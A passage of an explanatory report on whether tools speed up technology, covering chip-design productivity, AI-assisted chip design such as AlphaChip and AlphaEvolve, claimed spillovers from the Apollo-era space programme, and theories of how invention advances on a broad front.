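These savings are calculated from the productivity estimates, so they are not separate evidence that the tools worked. The 2001 chip had 3 million gates, which would take one designer 33 years at 91,000 gates a year, or 750 years at the 1990 rate of 4,000. The ITRS model put a designer's pay, overheads and software at roughly $460,000 a year by then, so the design would cost about $15 million at the first rate and $346 million at the second. Any error in the productivity estimates carries over to these costs, and it could be large. A Japanese industry group put productivity on newly designed logic in 1999 at 360,000 gates a year, about six times the Gartner Dataquest figure. *Measuring Progress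 and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) describes how the roadmap also based its forecasts on productivity estimates, assigning an expected gain to each future tool and assuming that the tool arrived on time.

Without the tools, nobody would have spent $7.7 billion designing a chip for a portable gadget. Companies would have made simpler chips, as the roadmap acknowledged. So the tools mostly let teams attempt larger designs. The example chip grew from 3 million gates in 2001 to 48.9 million in 2011, about 16 times as many, while productivity rose 13-fold, so the work needed increased only from 33 designer-years to 41.

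In 2001 the planners wanted the amount of logic per designer to rise almost a hundredfold by 2016, but they planned to cut the time for a new design only from 12 months to 9. Actual design times may have differed from this target, but it shows what the industry wanted from its tools. A company whose rivals will soon have twice as many transistors to work with has good reason to use a productivity gain to design a more ambitious chip rather than finish sooner.

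Productivity growth did not accelerate either. Gates per designer grew by 33% a year from 1990 to 2001 and by 29% a year from 2001 to 2011, so the doubling time went from about 2.4 years to 2.7. The estimates are uncertain enough that this difference is best read as no change.

Some of the work also moved to people the series does not count. By 2011 designers were filling much of the available silicon with memory and repeated cores, which do nothing useful without software. The ITRS estimated that demand for software was doubling every ten months, while productivity in writing the software closest to the hardware doubled only every five years. In its model, the example chip's software cost more to design than its hardware between 2007 and 2010.

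### What the steady pace of Moore's law cost

Designers' productivity is only one part of progress in computing. A broader measure is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years, an observation known as Moore's law. This growth depends on factories and materials as well as design, and computers help with all three.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared this progress with the research that went into it. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. For Moore's law, they took the growth rate as a constant 35% a year. To count the researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's spending went on chips. They divided the total by the earnings of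 American men with university degrees. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number.

That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. Counting only spending closely tied to chips lowers the factor to 8, and one of the broader measures raises it to 26. For Intel alone it is 347, but this mostly reflects Intel's growth, since in 1971 it was a new company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The version published in 2020 kept the 18-fold figure.

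The method could exaggerate the fall in research productivity if it misses research at early firms that have since disappeared, which is why the study includes companies such as Fairchild. Help from outside the industry, such as a discovery in materials science, would bias the result the other way by making chip researchers look more productive. Any benefit from better design software and faster computers beyond what firms paid for them would have the same effect. Researchers in 2014 had much better tools than researchers in 1971, yet it still took 18 times as many of them to produce the same percentage growth.

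It may be odd to expect percentage growth, though. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips have become tens of millions of times as dense since the early 1970s, so each new doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first one did, and it asks why that should take the same number of people. Productivity has soared when measured in transistors added per researcher. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it matters less for the claim about automated engineering, because a lasting rise in growth and self-sustaining acceleration both concern the growth rate. For either to happen without extra researchers, each doubling has to get no harder, or tools have to make up the difference.

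Better tools may have kept a steady pace going, but there is good evidence that they did not raise it. Simulation, logic synthesis and block reuse all arrived after 1971, and the growth rate did not rise after any of them. By 2011 the roadmap showed the capability of chip technology doubling only every three years, or growing 26% a year.

The first half is harder to prove. Firms treated Moore's law as a target, and a firm with a target might use better tools to employ fewer researchers instead of going faster, so a steady pace alone isn't evidence of whether the tools helped. But research effort rose 18-fold when it could have fallen, so the tools plainly did not cancel out the growing difficulty. They probably offset part of it, since no plausible number of people could draw billions of transistors by hand, but nobody has measured how much. Bloom and colleagues add that research productivity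 in chips may have fallen so fast partly because the industry pushed so hard and used up the easier ideas sooner.

The same economists found that research productivity also fell outside chipmaking. It fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and it declined in more than 85% of the firms they studied. For the American economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 after the 1930s, while research effort rose 23-fold. Even in computing, where tools contribute most directly to making better tools, people had to supply a growing share of the effort.

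### AI in chip design

Newer tools use machine learning for jobs that older software did by fixed search methods or left to engineers. The most disputed is AlphaChip, which Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It decides where to put the large blocks on a chip, mainly memories. The program places one block at a time and, once all are placed, receives a score based on the wires' estimated length and crowding. A neural network learns from many of these attempts, so it should do better on the next chip. The paper reported layouts made in under six hours that were as good as, or better than, those that took engineers months.

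In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had skipped the training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. They also reported that Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI processors, the TPUs, and that the wires in its layouts were 3.2% shorter than in the engineers' layouts in the first generation and 6.2% shorter in the third. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but it does not show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Google's designs are private. Even if Google's figures are right, the gains are a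 few per cent in one stage of the work.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best. It found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit, and engineers accepted the change after checking it. According to the company's report, the ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving later in the process. AlphaEvolve achieved a larger gain in kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. It made one important kernel 23% faster on average, and cut the time to train Google's Gemini model by 1%. A 23% speed-up removes about 19% of a kernel's running time, so the 1% saving implies that this kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Optimising the kernel took days instead of months.

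Chipmakers have reported large savings on single tasks. When a factory introduces a new manufacturing process, designers have to redraw a library of several thousand standard cells, the small circuits they use to build everything else. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that this used to take ten people most of a year, and that an AI system could do most of it in a few days on a couple of processors. Another Nvidia program designed adding circuits that were up to 25% smaller than a commercial tool's and just as fast. Nvidia's Hopper processor contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

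Start-ups want to automate the whole process. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design the chips that will run better AI. In *Design Conductor* (2026), the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had gone from a 219-word specification to the finished layout of a small processor in 12 hours, without human help. This comes much closer to Drexler's picture of an engineer who simply states the goals. But the processor was far simpler than a commercial one, and its layout was based on an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make it as designed.

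A commercial chip still takes years to deliver. Google's first TPU was unusually quick, taking 15 months from the start of design to use in data centres. Nvidia announced its Rubin processors in June 2024 and planned to deliver them in the second half of 2026. It releases a new generation every year by developing several at once. After the layout is finished, a factory needs months to make the first advanced chips, and engineers then test them and often have to correct the masks. If a chip takes 24 months and placing the blocks takes two of them, doing that step instantly would shorten the total time by about 8%.

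## Did the space programme produce the advances in materials, computing and CAD credited to it?

Supporters of the space programme credit it with advancing other people's technologies, whereas toolmakers and chip designers used their own products to make better ones. The annual budget of NASA, the American space agency, rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices, and at the peak its contractors employed almost 377,000 people. This spending helped bring early chips into production and paid for an important computer program for analysing structures. But most of the inventions credited to the space programme came from elsewhere, often before NASA existed, and economists have found little sign that the spending made American industry more productive.

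### Why spacecraft might advance other technologies

A spacecraft has to be light. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon, so each extra kilogram on board needed more than 60 kilograms of rocket and fuel. A spacecraft also has to work the first time and be reliable, because nobody can repair it on the way. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), an economic history of the space race, quotes Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at the Marshall Space Flight Center. He pointed out that you can't tell an astronaut to take the next rocket if his fails. Marshall therefore asked its contractors to give up mass production "with acceptable errors" and get each item right at the first attempt.

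These requirements create demand for strong, light materials, for small electronics with few joints that can break, and for software that finds faults in a design before anyone builds it. Such technologies are usually too expensive for ordinary manufacturers when they are new, but a space agency will pay for them. Its orders let suppliers gain experience and cut their prices until other industries start buying. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a benefit to firms or fields other than the one that paid for the research.

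Herbert Kleiman made this argument about chips in his 1966 doctoral thesis, and Eldon Hall, who helped design the Apollo guidance computer, made it again thirty years later. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, in *Mission Economy* (2021), used Apollo as a model for other government missions. NASA's leaders agree, and ExecutiveGov reported that its former administrator Bill Nelson said the agency's work "fuels economic growth". But as early as 1966 the economic historian Robert Fogel questioned whether research aimed at a mission would produce much of commercial use, and surveys of space scientists soon after the Moon landings suggested that NASA's role in most technologies had been incremental.

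One way to test the argument is to ask who invented each technology, who paid for the early work, and who used it first.

| Technology | Inventors | Who paid for the early work | First important users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuit | Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments (1958) and Robert Noyce at Fairchild (1959) | Mainly the two companies | The Air Force and NASA |
| APT, a language for programming machine tools | Douglas Ross's group at MIT (1956–59) | The Air Force | Aircraft makers |
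| Sketchpad, an interactive drawing program | Ivan Sutherland at MIT (1963) | Mainly the armed forces, through an MIT laboratory | Other researchers |
| DAC-1, a system for designing car bodies | General Motors and IBM (about 1959–64) | General Motors and IBM | General Motors |
| NASTRAN, a program for analysing structures | NASA and its contractors (1964–70) | NASA | NASA, then aircraft and car makers |
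| Strong carbon fibre | Laboratories in the United States, Japan and Britain (1958–64) | Union Carbide and the three governments | Aerospace firms and makers of sports equipment |
| Teflon | Roy Plunkett at DuPont (1938) | DuPont | The wartime atomic bomb project |

### Who bought the first chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines electronic components and their connections in one piece of material. Before it existed, workers soldered each transistor into place by hand, and the joints often failed. The American armed forces badly wanted something smaller and more reliable, but they funded the wrong solutions. The Navy put almost $5 million into modules that machines could assemble, but designed them around vacuum tubes just as transistors were replacing tubes. The Army then spent $26 million between 1958 and 1963 on stacks of tiny ceramic wafers, which integrated circuits soon made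 obsolete. Kilby and Noyce, who invented the chip, knew that the military would buy a good solution, so demand may well have encouraged them. But both had invented it by 1959, two years before President Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon.

Government was by far the largest early customer, as sales figures in History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* show.

| Year | Government share of chip shipments | Sold to the US government ($ million) | Sold to everyone else ($ million) |
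|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The government's purchases kept growing, but its share fell because sales to other buyers rose from about $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968.

These figures combine NASA with the armed forces, the CIA and several other agencies, and nobody knows exactly how much of the total was for Apollo. Hall put the number of chips at more than a million between 1962 and 1967, but the historian Andrew Butrica, who examined the question for NASA in *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2015), doubts this. A trade magazine reported in November 1964 that the entire programme had bought 200,000 so far, and an internal NASA report of 1965 counted 150,000 in the guidance computers. The Computer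 History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* says the computers used 200,000, at $20 to $30 each.

The boldest claim, from a NASA web page, is that by 1963 the Apollo designers at MIT had used some 60% of all the chips then available in the world. This could have been true briefly. Sixty per cent of 1962 shipments would be $2.4 million, or about 100,000 chips at $25 each. But to keep that share to the end of 1963, Apollo would have had to buy $12 million worth. Even at $30 each, that is 400,000 chips, twice as many as the magazine reported almost a year later.

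The other big customer was the Air Force, which announced in December 1962 that its Minuteman II missile would use chips. By 1965 it had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer, according to the Computer History Museum. Butrica considers the two shares "not knowable" from the official data, but he reports that suppliers had to deliver more than 4,000 chips a week for the missiles in 1965. That comes to about 200,000 a year, as many as the museum counts for all the Apollo computers. The weekly figure may be too low, since he also says that each missile used about 3,000 chips and that the factory made six or seven missiles a week, which would require at least 18,000 chips a week.

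So chips would have had a large government customer without Apollo. It is less clear whether government orders created the commercial market. Commercial customers bought few chips in the early 1960s because a chip could cost 50 times as much as the separate parts it replaced. In 1961 Texas Instruments cut its price from $435 to $76 in 90 days and still sold very few. In the spring of 1964 Fairchild began selling some chips for less than the equivalent parts, and for less than the chips cost to make. Within a year it had a single order for 500,000. In 1966 the computer maker Burroughs ordered 20 million, about twenty times even Hall's figure for Apollo.

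The historians Leslie Berlin and Christophe Lécuyer treat Noyce's decision to cut the price as the start of the commercial market, and they do not include government purchases in their explanation. Kleiman thought Fairchild was very unlikely to have cut the price without NASA's orders for its more expensive chips. He also believed Apollo reassured engineers who were unsure about the new technology, although he admitted this effect was impossible to measure.

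These accounts are compatible. Fairchild could afford to sell at a loss partly because it expected its costs to fall with experience, and by 1964 much of its experience came from government work. Fairchild supplied most of Apollo's chips, while Texas Instruments, Westinghouse and RCA supplied Minuteman, so Apollo probably mattered more to the price cut than its share of total sales suggests. But Fairchild already had a profitable transistor business, where it had used the same pricing strategy a few years earlier. Government orders probably made chips cheap sooner, perhaps by a few years, and Apollo probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

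NASA has a stronger claim to have helped with a less famous advance, the metal-oxide semiconductor (MOS) transistor, which almost all chips now use. Bell Laboratories invented it in 1960. It was slower than the usual kind but simpler to make, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip. In November 1963 NASA's Interplanetary Monitoring Platform, a satellite that measured radiation, carried the first chips into space. A later satellite in the series needed a much more complex system for encoding its data, which would have taken about 9,400 parts if built in the old way. Engineers reduced this to under 4,000 by using MOS transistors. General Micro Electronics became the first company to sell an MOS transistor in May 1964, and its first contract for an MOS chip was for this satellite, which flew in July 1966. IBM and Fairchild were already studying MOS transistors, so the technology would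 probably have succeeded anyway, but NASA took a risk on it when few other customers would.

NASA also researched chip manufacturing, mostly to find out why chips failed. Its engineers inspected them with electron microscopes, tested them with X-rays and infrared light, and helped to write standards for production lines that the armed forces also used. Butrica found a substantial amount of this work but says its influence is hard to trace, because there is little documentation of who outside NASA used it. The best evidence of its value is the failures that came after NASA closed its Electronics Research Center in 1970. The next year a faulty $5 chip caused the loss of a Mars probe worth about $60 million, and the agency later had to replace some 3,000 contaminated chips at a cost of about $4 million. These failures suggest that the research had been useful to NASA itself, though they aren't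 evidence that it helped anyone else. Kleiman considers NASA insignificant next to the Air Force as a sponsor of chip research.

### Where computer-aided design came from

The space programme had less to do with the origins of CAD. Chip design software came mostly from universities and electronics companies, although NASA did some work on it with universities and the armed forces. CAD for mechanical parts came mainly from the aircraft and car industries.

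CAD began with machine tools. Around 1949 John Parsons, a maker of helicopter rotor blades, persuaded the Air Force to pay for a milling machine that would follow numerical instructions, because aircraft wings needed curved parts that were very hard to cut by hand. MIT demonstrated one in 1952. Someone still had to calculate the cutter's position at every point along its path, which could take longer than cutting the part. From 1956 Douglas Ross's group at MIT wrote a language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools) to do these calculations. The programmer defined the part with points, lines, circles and surfaces, and described how the cutter should move along them. The computer worked out the coordinates, allowing for the width of the cutter, and produced a tape for the machine. The Air Force paid for the work, and aircraft companies helped write the program. Work on APT started two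 years before NASA opened in October 1958.

Sketchpad, which Ivan Sutherland wrote for his doctorate at MIT, let people draw directly on a computer screen with a light pen. The user could sketch a rough four-sided figure and tell the program to make its sides equal and its corners square, and the program would adjust the points to fit. It could also store a master drawing of a part, such as a bolt, and place copies of it. If the user changed the master, all the copies changed too. Modern CAD programs still work this way. Sutherland used the TX-2, an experimental computer at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran for the armed forces and which had worked mainly on air defence.

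General Motors began its own system, DAC-1, at about the same time to get new car bodies into production faster. Stylists shaped a car in clay and drew it on paper, and engineers then had to turn those curves into steel dies for pressing the body panels. DAC-1 could scan a drawing, store its curves mathematically, show them on a screen for engineers to change, and prepare instructions for a milling machine. In France, Paul de Casteljau at Citroën and Pierre Bézier at Renault independently worked out a way to define smooth curves with a few control points. Designers now use Bézier curves in car doors and typefaces, among other things. None of these projects depended on spaceflight, and car companies had enough reason to pay for CAD without it.

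NASA does deserve credit for NASTRAN (NASA Structural Analysis). A 1964 review of the agency's research found that several of its centres were each writing their own programs to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. NASA decided to replace them with a single general program and hired contractors, including Computer Sciences Corporation and MacNeal-Schwendler, to write it. The program used finite element analysis, the piece-by-piece method that Drexler later cited. NASA's engineers were using it by the end of the decade, and the agency released it to the public in 1970. Car makers, shipbuilders and civil engineers adopted it, and companies still sell programs descended from it.

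In this case the space programme worked much as the argument predicts. A rocket can shake itself to pieces, and NASA could not launch dozens of trial rockets to find the best structure, so it had an unusually strong reason to pay for good calculations. It then made the result available to industries that had not paid for it. John Swanson, who wrote ANSYS, another leading program, had also worked on space technology, analysing parts for nuclear rocket engines at Westinghouse.

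But NASA did not invent the method. Engineers at Boeing and the universities of California and Washington published an early version in 1956, for aircraft wings, and research groups in California and Germany were writing their own general programs in the 1960s. Without NASTRAN, other industries would probably have had similar software within a few years. NASA saved them some of that time and spared many firms the cost of writing a large program themselves.

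### Carbon fibre and Teflon

Carbon-fibre composites seem an obvious product of the space age because they are strong, stiff and very light. To make the fibre, manufacturers heat threads of a material such as rayon or acrylic, without letting them burn, until little but carbon is left. They then set the fibres in resin, which holds them in place and spreads the load between them.

Roger Bacon made extremely strong carbon fibres at a Union Carbide laboratory in Ohio in 1958, and the Air Force later supported the company's work on turning rayon into a commercial fibre. At a government institute in Osaka, Akio Shindo found that acrylic was a better starting material. Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment then developed a process for making strong acrylic-based fibre in 1963 and licensed it to industry. Rolls-Royce tried the material in the fan blades of a jet engine, but the blades failed a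 bird-strike test in 1970. The Japanese company Toray began large-scale production in 1971, and fishing rods and golf clubs were among the first products to use much of it. Golfers would pay a high price for a better club, and a broken club did not put lives at risk.

NASA helped to bring carbon fibre into airliners, but the Moon landings shouldn't get the credit. The agency's main contribution came later, and much of it came from the part that works on aeroplanes. From the 1970s, NASA paid Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed to make tail and wing parts from composites and put them on airliners. Airlines flew these parts for years while engineers checked how they aged. Aircraft makers needed this evidence before they could trust composites in larger structures, and no single company had much reason to collect it for its competitors. The space programme itself used composites in the doors of the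 Space Shuttle's cargo bay.

Teflon predates the space programme. Roy Plunkett discovered it by accident at DuPont in 1938, while he was working on refrigerants. The atomic bomb project used it to protect equipment from corrosive gas, and a French company was selling Teflon-coated pans by 1956, two years before NASA existed. NASA later used Teflon in spacesuits and elsewhere, and the publicity is probably why many people believe that non-stick pans are a by-product of the space programme. Some materials did come from NASA's work, such as memory foam, which a contractor developed for aircraft seats in 1966, but they are generally less important than the ones people wrongly attribute to it.

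### The returns claimed in the 1970s

Case studies can miss benefits that nobody thought to look for, and people who collect success stories tend not to collect failures. In the 1970s NASA's supporters had figures that seemed to avoid both problems. *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, written by the consultant Henry Hertzfeld in the mid-1980s, reviewed how researchers had arrived at those figures.

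The Midwest Research Institute published the first estimate in 1971. It took the growth in American output, subtracted the part that came from more labour and capital, then subtracted estimates for education, health, working hours and other influences, and attributed the rest to research. It concluded that the $29 billion NASA spent from 1959 to 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about seven dollars for each dollar spent. But the institute had calculated the return on all American research, public and private, and assumed that NASA's was the same, so its estimate cannot be used to judge whether space research was better or worse than any other kind.

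NASA then paid for a more elaborate study by the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics. *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans, 1976) separated NASA's research from other research and estimated how each affected productivity. Hertzfeld reports that it found a return of 14 to 1, or 43% a year. According to Chase's model, if NASA spent an extra $1 billion every year from 1975, the American economy would be producing $23 billion more a year by 1984.

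Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the study in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977). GAO called the study useful as exploratory research but concluded that it "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were so large. About $21 billion of the forecast $23 billion came from the estimated effect on technology and productivity.

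There were good reasons to distrust Chase's result. Chase had only about 15 years of data on NASA's spending, which is very little for an equation with several variables, and tried about 60 versions before choosing the one it considered best. If those had been 60 unrelated tests, about three would have passed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance by chance. The versions were related, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but choosing a favourite from so many makes an impressive result less surprising. NASA's research also amounted to only about a quarter of one per cent of national output, less than the error in measuring that output.

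In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with corrected data covering a longer period. This time the estimated effect on productivity was not statistically different from zero. Hertzfeld thought that other evidence clearly showed some benefit from NASA's research, but that this method could not measure it. This seems right, so no one should still quote the figures of 7 to 1 or 14 to 1.

### A comparison of counties

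Kantor and Whalley's study is much more convincing because it compares places that had a lot of space work with places that had little. The difficulty with such a comparison is that NASA chose its contractors for their ability. A county with excellent electronics firms would win contracts, but it might have grown quickly without them. To get around this, the two economists used what the CIA had written about the Soviet Union:

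1. They took declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology and extracted the scientific terms. The Soviet programme needed many of the same things as the American one, but its planners did not choose technologies to suit American firms.
2. They compared these terms with the text of American patents from before 1958, to find out which industries in which counties already worked on similar things.
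3. They classed each industry in each county as having high or low "space capability", depending on whether its score was above the median.
4. They compared how the groups changed after the space race began, looking separately at transport equipment and electronics, the two sectors that received 89% of NASA's contract money.

The 2023 version of the study covered 86 urban counties and 19 broad manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1992. Places with high and low capability had been growing at similar rates before 1958, which makes it more likely that the later difference was due to the space race. The results changed little when the economists allowed for military spending and the number of scientists in each county.

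NASA's contracts made the industries that received them much bigger. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, output and capital grew by about 35% to 50% relative to other places and industries. But the economists found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The space industries made more because they used more workers and equipment, not because they became noticeably more productive. The effects were also no larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although the effects of a new technology should grow as it spreads.

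The 2023 version found that inventors moved to counties with space work, so some of the research capacity those counties gained was lost by other places.

The economists also estimated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output that each dollar of government spending produces. The published estimate is about 0.3, or 30 cents per dollar of NASA spending. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The 2023 version had put the multiplier at 1.6, close to the 1.8 found by a survey of similar studies, and had used the same output estimates to calculate a return to society of 77% a year. A change this large makes any exact figure look doubtful, and the 77% should not be relied on. Still, if the space programme had produced large spillovers, its multiplier should be higher than that of ordinary spending, and neither estimate is. *Moonshot*,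 the published version (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the economic effects as "only modest".

Kantor argues that the space race mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. This explanation fits chips and structural analysis well. It also fits NASA's budget, about 91% of which went to development and 9% to basic research, by the agency's own estimate.

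However, a county-level study of manufacturing could miss several kinds of benefit. It counts NASA's contracts with companies but not its spending at universities and its own research centres, where the work was probably more basic. It also leaves out benefits abroad and in services, such as better weather forecasts and satellite communications. It divides manufacturing into only 19 industries, so it cannot separate a small new field like chipmaking from the rest of electronics.

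Falling prices can also hide productivity gains, because the study measures productivity by the value of what firms sell. If a chipmaker learns to make twice as many chips with the same workers and machines, but the price falls by half, its revenue stays the same and so does its measured productivity. The benefit goes to its customers, who may be in another industry or another state.

The most serious gap is that a comparison between counties can't detect gains from technologies that spread quickly to the whole country, because everyone becomes more productive at once. The economists partly checked for this by comparing whole industries across the country, and found that those with NASA contracts grew larger but not more productive. That check can't detect a gain that reached other industries as well. NASA distributed NASTRAN, for example, through a software centre at the University of Georgia,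 and an engineer in Detroit could use it as easily as one in a county full of NASA contractors.

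## Does technology advance through a few demanding projects or on a broad front?

The space programme mostly sped up technologies that other people had already started. This fits a more general claim, which the economist Robin Hanson has also applied to AI, that technology advances because many people in many fields make small advances, so no single project or tool drives overall progress. If so, automated engineering can speed up technology broadly only by helping many fields directly, or by helping a few whose progress then spreads to the rest. Patent records suggest that progress does spread, but mainly to closely related fields.

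### Customers and inventors

Progress might be broad simply because customers are everywhere. In the 1950s and 1960s the American economist Jacob Schmookler argued that demand largely determines how much people invent, and for whom. He assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible. A bigger market attracts more invention, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people run into the problems it could solve.

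*Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) describes Schmookler's main test. Schmookler counted patents on capital goods, such as machinery, by the industry that would use them, and compared the counts with each industry's investment. Across up to 23 industries, including railways, glass and sugar, investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents. Inventors patented about twice as many inventions for an industry that invested twice as much as another.

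Schmookler thought knowledge also mattered. When he sorted patents by the industry that made the invention, sales accounted for only about 43% of the variation, because industries with more science to draw on produced more inventions per dollar of sales. He thought these industries then supplied whichever customers would pay, much as American toolmakers moved from supplying gun makers to supplying bicycle makers.

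Schmookler's sample was small and contained many older industries, so Scherer repeated the test with 15,112 patents that 443 large American companies received over ten months in 1976 and 1977. Four students read every patent to work out who would use the invention. In this sample, investment accounted for 54% of the variation in capital-goods inventions, or 38% on a logarithmic scale. For new materials, demand accounted for only 15% to 20%. So demand matters, but probably a good deal less than Schmookler's figures suggest. Scherer also had to leave out the 34% of patents whose uses were too broad to assign to particular industries, and these may be the ones that matter most for technology as a whole.

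By the 1970s several studies of individual firms had concluded that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg criticised these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979). Their main objection, according to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), was that the studies confused demand with need. People wanted to travel faster for thousands of years before anyone built a railway, so the need can't explain why railways appeared when they did. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand was indispensable, but they wanted evidence that it had changed, with customers willing to buy more at the same price.

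Chidamber and Kon add that the method of a study tends to determine its answer. Researchers who look at recent, successful products usually find that a customer's request came first, while those who go back further often find science that nobody intended for that use. High-fructose corn syrup, for example, came out of medical research on how cells process food. Members of a British team led by Langrish asked one another where particular innovations had originated, and gave different answers from the same facts. *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the demand-pull model, finds few traces of the model in the current literature.

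### Lagging parts and new combinations

The historian Thomas Hughes looked instead at how engineers choose their problems. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, he borrowed the military term "reverse salient", a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind, to describe the part of a system that lags. Engineers concentrate on that part because improving anything else does little good. Edison's direct-current networks could supply only customers close to the generator, since longer lines needed too much copper. His three-wire layout saved copper without solving the problem, which engineers eventually overcame with a rival alternating-current system. Watt's leaking cylinder was a lagging part too. In Hughes's account, a demanding project can concentrate people's efforts, but once they fix one part, another holds the system back.

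The economist Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, and that each can become a component of later ones. He and Wolfgang Polak had already tried out this idea in a computer simulation that wired logic circuits together at random and kept those that met one of a list of needs. By building on the simpler circuits it had kept, the simulation eventually produced circuits that could add eight-bit numbers.

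The idea that inventions combine existing ideas goes back at least to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of Edison, who combined his lamp with the existing idea of a gas distribution network. It also describes how astronomers sharpened the Hubble Space Telescope's first, blurred images with existing algorithms, which doctors later used in early screening for disease.

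A hundred technologies form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. Combinations are therefore unlikely to run out, and the pace of progress depends more on how quickly people can find and test the good ones. This favours automated engineering, which is good at searching. But easier searching can change what firms search for. In Bazzichi and colleagues' mathematical model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors overtake each new product sooner. Under some conditions, firms attempt bolder combinations as they begin to automate research, then return to safer ones as automation goes further. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite an analysis by Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Productive scientists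 may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect on output.

Drexler's own account of technology in *Engines of Creation* is evolutionary, which fits the broad-front claim well. He traced the space shuttle back through jets, biplanes and gliders to kites, and also through military missiles to fireworks. He quoted Ralph Gomory, IBM's director of research, who thought technology was much more evolutionary than most people imagine. Engineering methods also evolve, as engineers keep the handbook standards and ways of organising research that work. Drexler argued that a ban in one country could not stop the advance, because companies and armies compete all over the world.

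This is compatible with his belief that AI would be the ultimate tool, since a tool that engineers use in every field could speed up all of them. But much of the trial and error he described was physical. Charles Goodyear spent years trying to make natural rubber usable before he accidentally dropped some, mixed with sulphur, on a hot stove. Design software would have helped him only if it could also simulate the chemistry.

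The four accounts lead to different expectations for automated engineering:

| Account | Main influence on the pace | What to expect if only design becomes faster |
|---|---|---|
| Schmookler | The size of markets | More inventions, mostly for industries that are already investing heavily |
| Hughes | The part of a system that lags | Large gains where design is the lagging part, and small ones elsewhere |
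| Arthur | The existing technologies that people can combine | More combinations, with some delay while new components become available |
| Drexler | How fast people can vary and test designs | Large gains wherever calculation can replace physical tests |

### Two studies that traced inventions backwards

In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to find out where new technology came from by working back from finished products. The Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, covered 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. The *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists looked in each system for technology that its predecessor had not used, then traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea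 and the work to test it. They found 710 events, considering only work done since the Second World War. Each team had about three months.

The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, and traced only 0.3% to science without a practical goal. About 95% of the knowledge came from work the Defense Department had paid for directly or indirectly, although the department accounted for only about $10 billion of the $16 billion the country had spent on such research. The researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system in 61% of cases.

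These figures seem to favour demanding projects, but other results from the same study favour the broad front. Each system improved through a combination of perhaps 100 to 300 advances, most of them fairly insignificant alone, rather than through one or two great inventions. The four most widely used groups of scientific advances were in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Researchers had done most of that work independently of any particular weapon, though they knew what problems the designers faced. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system.

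Projects produced some of the technology they needed. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development had started, even though officials had approved Lance on the assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed. A demanding project seems to be a good way to find out what is missing and get people to supply it.

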